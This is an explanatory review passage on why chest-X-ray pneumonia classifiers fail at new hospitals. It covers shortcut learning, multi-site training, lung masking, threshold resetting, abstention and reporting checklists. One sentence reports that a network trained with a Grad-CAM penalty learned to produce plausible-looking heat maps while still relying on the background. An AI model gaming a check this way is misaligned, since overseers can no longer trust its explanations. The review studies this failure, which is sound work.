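CAD4Kids was probably developed from a small dataset and without a pretrained network. Sun and colleagues describe what seems to be the same system, which Mahomed and colleagues built from 858 children's radiographs using hand-specified texture features and an older type of classifier. Its AUC was 0.850. For comparison, Sun and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 96.3% for an expert's readings of children's radiographs, measured against a panel's readings.

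Much larger general-purpose models also make serious mistakes on images of children. Muringathuparambil and colleagues tested MedGemma, a model that answers questions about medical images, on individual cases. It reported a normal heart size in an infant with a large collection of fluid around the heart. It found a swallowed object on an upright radiograph but missed the same object when the child was lying down and rotated. These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The researchers note that children make up less than 1% to about 3% of the images in the four large public collections they list.

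Few studies measure whether a program that reads radiographs accurately also improves what doctors do. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns* compared a commercial program with one emergency physician, using CT as the reference. The program was already part of the hospital's image system, so its output may have influenced which patients had a CT scan and entered the study. The physician had no clinical information and so may have performed worse than in real practice. The study was retrospective and does not show that the program improved decisions or patients' health.

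A randomised trial in Brazil should give better evidence. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for testing LuAna, a tool developed with the Brazilian Ministry of Health from public radiographs and images from several Brazilian centres. Clinics in nine cities start without the tool and switch to it in a random order. After the switch, a general practitioner first reads the radiograph alone, then sees the program's score and heat map and can revise the reading. Comparing each doctor's two readings separates the tool's effect from differences between doctors, and the staggered start helps separate it from changes over time.

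In a retrospective external test, LuAna detected consolidation with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a consolidation, it would detect 95 of them and raise 270 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms would be correct. The tool will therefore help doctors in the trial only if they recognise and overrule many false alarms.

Data collection began in January 2026 and was due to finish in September, with results expected by January 2027. The trial's main outcome is how often doctors' readings agree with those of thoracic radiologists. A good result would show that the tool helps general practitioners read radiographs, but not that their patients recover faster or receive fewer unnecessary antibiotics. Because the trial includes only adults, it also would not show whether the tool helps in children's primary care, where *AI-driven diagnosis of pneumococcal infections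 in children* notes that specialist readers are often unavailable.

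## What makes such a model more reliable?

For a team with a few thousand radiographs, the easiest remedy is to reset the decision threshold for each hospital that uses the network. This helps only if the network still scores that hospital's pneumonia cases higher than its other cases. Training on data from several hospitals and restricting the network to the lungs can both improve how it ranks cases, but each has also made results worse in some experiments. Most of the evidence comes from much larger datasets than a small team has.

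### Training on several hospitals

Training on X-rays from several hospitals exposes the network to more machines and patients, so the peculiarities of any one hospital should matter less. But disease rates differ between hospitals, so the network can predict the label by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, as it did when Zech and colleagues deliberately varied the rates.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital makes a model worse. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 networks on one or two of four large collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) for nine labels. They divided the test images from two hospitals into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group, so that a good result at one hospital could not make up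 for a bad one at the other.

Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though the test included images from that hospital. For pneumonia, whose rate ranged from 1.3% at the NIH to 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR, worst-group accuracy rose in few settings and fell sharply in many. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose in groups whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell in the others, as expected if the networks were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

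To remove the clue, the researchers discarded disease-free images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. Raising a rate from p to q this way keeps only p/q of that hospital's images. Matching the NIH's pneumonia rate (1.3%) to MIMIC-CXR's (6.8%) would keep about 19% of the NIH images.

Matching the rates improved the result in 45 of the 47 settings, but only 33 of them then beat training on a single hospital. Where the second hospital had already helped, matching made the result worse in 26 of 61 settings, probably because it discarded so many images. With the total number of images fixed, training on two hospitals with matched rates did worse than training on one in only 16% of settings. A small team that can label only a fixed number of radiographs faces much the same choice. However, the test favoured the two-hospital networks because it used images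 from both of their training hospitals and none from a third.

Some of the benefit may also have come from the networks flagging disease more readily. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, which suggests that the networks missed most cases at one of the hospitals. Discarding normal images makes disease more common in the training data, so a network flags more patients at the same threshold, even if it still uses the hospital as a clue.

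Training on data from two hospitals instead of one gave small gains when the network was tested on a third. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compares a DenseNet-121 trained on both CheXpert and NIH data with the better of two networks trained on only one of those datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.025 across five findings. Only consolidation had a lower AUC with combined training, at 0.694, compared with 0.706 for CheXpert alone and 0.614 for NIH alone.

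Training images from many hospitals may still lack variety if the hospitals are all in one country. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten networks on 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospitals. The networks did about as well as radiologists on British patients but transferred poorly to a hospital in Granada, Spain. They also often failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases. The researchers had labelled all images from before 2019 as negative, so the networks could have used an image's age as a shortcut at every hospital.

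When the number of training images is fixed, including images from a different machine can also lower accuracy at the original hospital. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues retrained their network on 300 radiographs, replacing about a third with images from the General Electric machine. Half the images from each machine showed COVID-19, so the machine did not predict the label. The AUC on the first hospital's Fujifilm images still fell by 0.080 compared with training on that hospital's Fujifilm images alone. Taking half the training images from the second hospital's identical Fujifilm machine made no significant difference. They did not test whether including General Electric images in training improved the AUC on images from that machine.

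### Restricting the network to the lungs

Cropping or masking a radiograph to the lungs removes markers, image borders and other body parts that a network could use as shortcuts. Usually a second network, trained to outline the lungs, finds the area to keep.

The strongest external result comes from *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which compared several ways of separating COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal radiographs. One was to erase everything outside the lungs before classification. Another, called ISNet, leaves the image whole but changes the training: for each training image, the program calculates a heat map of what contributed to the answer and adds a penalty for any contribution from outside the lungs. Once trained, an ISNet needs no lung outlines. These are the scores on radiographs from outside hospitals, as the F1 score averaged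 over the three classes:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.546 |
| Lungs outlined first, background erased | 0.645 |
| ISNet, original version | 0.773 |
| ISNet, three faster versions | 0.715 to 0.770 |
| Penalty based on Grad-CAM heat maps | 0.466 |

Erasing the background helped, but the network then used the erased area and the edges of the lungs as shortcuts. The penalty based on Grad-CAM backfired because the network learned to produce maps that looked right while still using the background.

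The benefit of training on the lungs alone depends on how misleading the background is. Heat maps showed that the ordinary network relied heavily on text and marks in these images. The benefit also varied by disease when Sourget et al. tested their PadChest networks on whole NIH images. Training on the lungs alone did not help with pneumonia. For pneumothorax, it gave the best AUC, 0.60 against 0.56 for training on whole images. For an enlarged heart, it gave 0.58 against 0.72, presumably because the mask removed the heart.

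Cropping usually lowers a model's score on internal tests. *Enhancing the Generalizability of Deep Learning–Based Models for Lung Field Segmentation* cites a pneumonia classifier with an accuracy of 97.4% on whole images and 95.4% on segmented ones. Such a drop could come from losing a shortcut, or from losing signs of disease, since standard masks leave out the part of the lung behind the heart. An internal test cannot distinguish between these causes. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), tight masks lowered the average F1 score, and a wider margin around the lungs recovered part of the loss.

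Even a perfectly cropped image retains traces of the collection it came from. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) tested this on 2,678 images, about as many as a small team might have, by training an ImageNet-pretrained VGG16 to recognise each image's collection. The F1 score fell from 0.93 on whole images to 0.78 on segmented lungs, still well above chance. Compton and colleagues kept only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image, and a network still identified the right one of four collections 73% of the time. Cropping therefore cannot replace matching disease rates across collections.

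### Fine-tuning on local radiographs

A hospital can also continue training the network on its own labelled images to adapt it to the local machines and patients. There is little evidence that doing this with a few hundred radiographs helps. When Neo retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 400 RSNA images, the AUC rose by only 0.017, which is within the margin of error. Three very small networks gained about 0.02 each when retrained in full.

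Local training may achieve more than these experiments show. Neo went through the 400 images twice in batches of 64, which gave about 14 weight updates. The ResNet-18's frozen backbone, trained on very small images, probably also limited its gain. Training more layers for longer might help, but it would also make memorising the 400 images easier. A backbone pretrained on chest radiographs should need fewer local labels.

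Local images can introduce a new shortcut. If a hospital takes its pneumonia cases from the wards and its normal radiographs from outpatients, the network can learn to recognise the portable X-ray machine used on the wards instead of pneumonia. The hospital also has to keep some labelled images out of training to test the network. If it holds out 200 images and 58 of them show pneumonia, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

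### Resetting the threshold

Changing the threshold needs far less data because it adjusts one number instead of thousands of weights. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) show how much the threshold can affect sensitivity. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on 76,491 NIH radiographs and used 13,795 more to set a threshold for each finding. On CheXpert images, the network still separated patients with fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) from those without it well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the NIH threshold, its sensitivity fell from 42% to 0.8%, or one case in 121. A vision transformer trained the same way detected no cases.

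Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds again on a local sample. With labels, a hospital can simply pick the threshold that gives the sensitivity it needs. Vangala and colleagues tested a rule that needs no labelled images from the new site, only an estimate of how common pneumonia is there:

1. Run the network on a batch of unlabelled radiographs from the new site.
2. Obtain an estimate π of the share that show pneumonia, from some source other than the network.
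3. Sort the radiographs by score, from highest to lowest.
4. Set the threshold so that the share of radiographs at or above it is as close to π as possible without exceeding it.

In symbols, the threshold is the smallest t for which

(number of images with score ≥ t) / n ≤ π

where n is the number of images in the batch. For the 618 official test images and a π of 62.5%, the rule flags the 386 with the highest scores. It uses only the order of the scores, so it still works if a different machine raises all of them. That is why it can correct a threshold that suited the training pool but was too low for the official test split.

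The rule raised the nine networks' average balanced accuracy from 0.787 to 0.863, compared with 0.870 for the best possible threshold. In this experiment, π was apparently the true share of pneumonia cases in the test split. A hospital would not know the exact share among its own patients.

If π is right, the rule flags exactly as many patients as have the disease, so the number of false alarms equals the number of missed cases. On the official test split, a balanced accuracy of 0.863 then implies about 40 of each. The thresholds chosen on validation images had missed about 10 cases and raised about 92 false alarms per network. The rule therefore raised balanced accuracy by reducing false alarms, but sensitivity fell from about 97% to 90%. A clinic that uses the network to rule out pneumonia might prefer the old threshold.

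Sensitivity falls more where pneumonia is rare. The invented network from earlier has an AUC of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 88% at the midpoint threshold. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the rule sets a threshold at which the network finds only about 69% of the patients who have it.

A wrong π does more damage. Suppose 290 of 1,000 children have pneumonia, the share found in Bangladesh, but the hospital uses the 62.5% prevalence from the Guangzhou test split. The rule flags 625 children, so even if the network ranks the children perfectly, at least 335 are false alarms and specificity cannot exceed 53%. If the hospital assumes 10% instead, the rule flags 100 children and misses at least 190 of the 290 with pneumonia.

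The estimate of π must also use the same definition of pneumonia as the labels, and it goes out of date when an outbreak begins or the hospital changes whom it sends for an X-ray. A hospital could estimate π by having a radiologist read 200 recent radiographs. If 29% showed pneumonia, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The hospital could then set the threshold directly from those labels. Vangala and colleagues do not propose the rule for general use because it needs a credible outside estimate of π.

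The rule also cannot help a network that no longer ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without it. With the network of Xin and colleagues, it would have flagged the right number of American children, but most of them would not have had pneumonia.

### Holding back doubtful answers

A program can also abstain on doubtful images and pass them to a doctor. A simple measure of doubt is the margin, the distance between an image's score and the threshold.

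Chapagai and colleagues tested whether keeping only the more confident half of a network's flags reduces errors, using 12 findings that included pneumonia. On the Vietnamese VinDr images, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the largest margins. Across both networks and all three image collections, keeping the more confident half lowered the share of wrong flags by 6 to 14 percentage points. This gain is modest, and on the Vietnamese images the half held back contained about a third of the correct flags, so a doctor would still have to read that half too.

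They also tested whether heat maps could identify wrong answers, by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the margin never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. It made detection worse for DenseNet-121 on the Vietnamese images, because concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors on the NIH images but fewer on the Vietnamese ones.

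A network can be confident about an image unlike any it has seen, so detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting those the network is unsure about. Compton and colleagues found that the internal features of every disease network they trained could be used to separate the four collections almost perfectly, including collections the network had not been trained on. An alarm based on such features would therefore go off at almost any new hospital, whether or not the network failed there, though it could still alert a hospital that a machine had been replaced. No published study appears to have shown that rejecting unfamiliar radiographs makes a small pneumonia network safe at a new hospital.

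### What a study should report

Vangala and colleagues recommend reporting seven details with any headline score. The table adds an external test and gives the failure that each item helps readers detect:

| What to report | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| How the images were split, and whether by patient | A random split that rewards patient leakage or traces of file handling |
| Whether the backbone was frozen or fine-tuned | Crediting a network's design with a gain that came from its training |
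| The threshold and the images used to choose it | A sensitivity and specificity that depend on having seen the test labels |
| Balanced accuracy, or sensitivity and specificity | A high accuracy earned by favouring the commoner answer |
| Where calibration was fitted and where it was tested | Probabilities that hold only for the validation images |
| A confidence interval and the variation it covers | Ranking networks by differences due to chance |
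| A check for shift between training and test images | Treating a test set as a random sample of the training source when it is not |
| An external test, with the origin of its images traced | A shortcut shared by the training and internal test images, or an "outside" set that contains training images |

A team that adapts its network to a new hospital also needs to state which local images it used. If it chose the threshold using the test images, the test is no longer fully external. Studies with several hospitals should report results for each one, because a network can raise its pooled AUC by recognising which hospital an image came from.

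Two checklists already cover much of this. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is for studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe the evaluation data, how well the model ranks patients, its calibration and thresholds, and the uncertainty of its results. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers the images in more detail. Its items include how researchers acquired and divided the images, how they handled missing data, how much readers disagreed, what patients were in each part of the split, and whether researchers tested the model on external data. It also covers sample size, robustness, registration and access to the study protocol.

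No recent review appears to have measured how often pneumonia X-ray studies follow either checklist, but reviews in related fields suggest large gaps. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 22 machine-learning studies met an average of 28% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist. Those studies predicted the course of COVID-19, and some may predate the checklist.

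Scores on CLAIM are higher, but the average doesn't show which items are missing. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 34 imaging studies met 71% of the updated checklist. Nearly all described their aims and data sources, but only 32% tested on external data and 18% reported how much readers disagreed. The dental X-ray studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* averaged 73%, and none tested on external data.

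A study can follow a reporting checklist and still publish incorrect results. Masoomi and colleagues report that they followed TRIPOD+AI, and they kept the Kuwaiti radiographs out of training, cross-validation and tuning, but their published calibration score is impossible given the errors they list. Readers can discover this only because the paper reports both the score and the errors.
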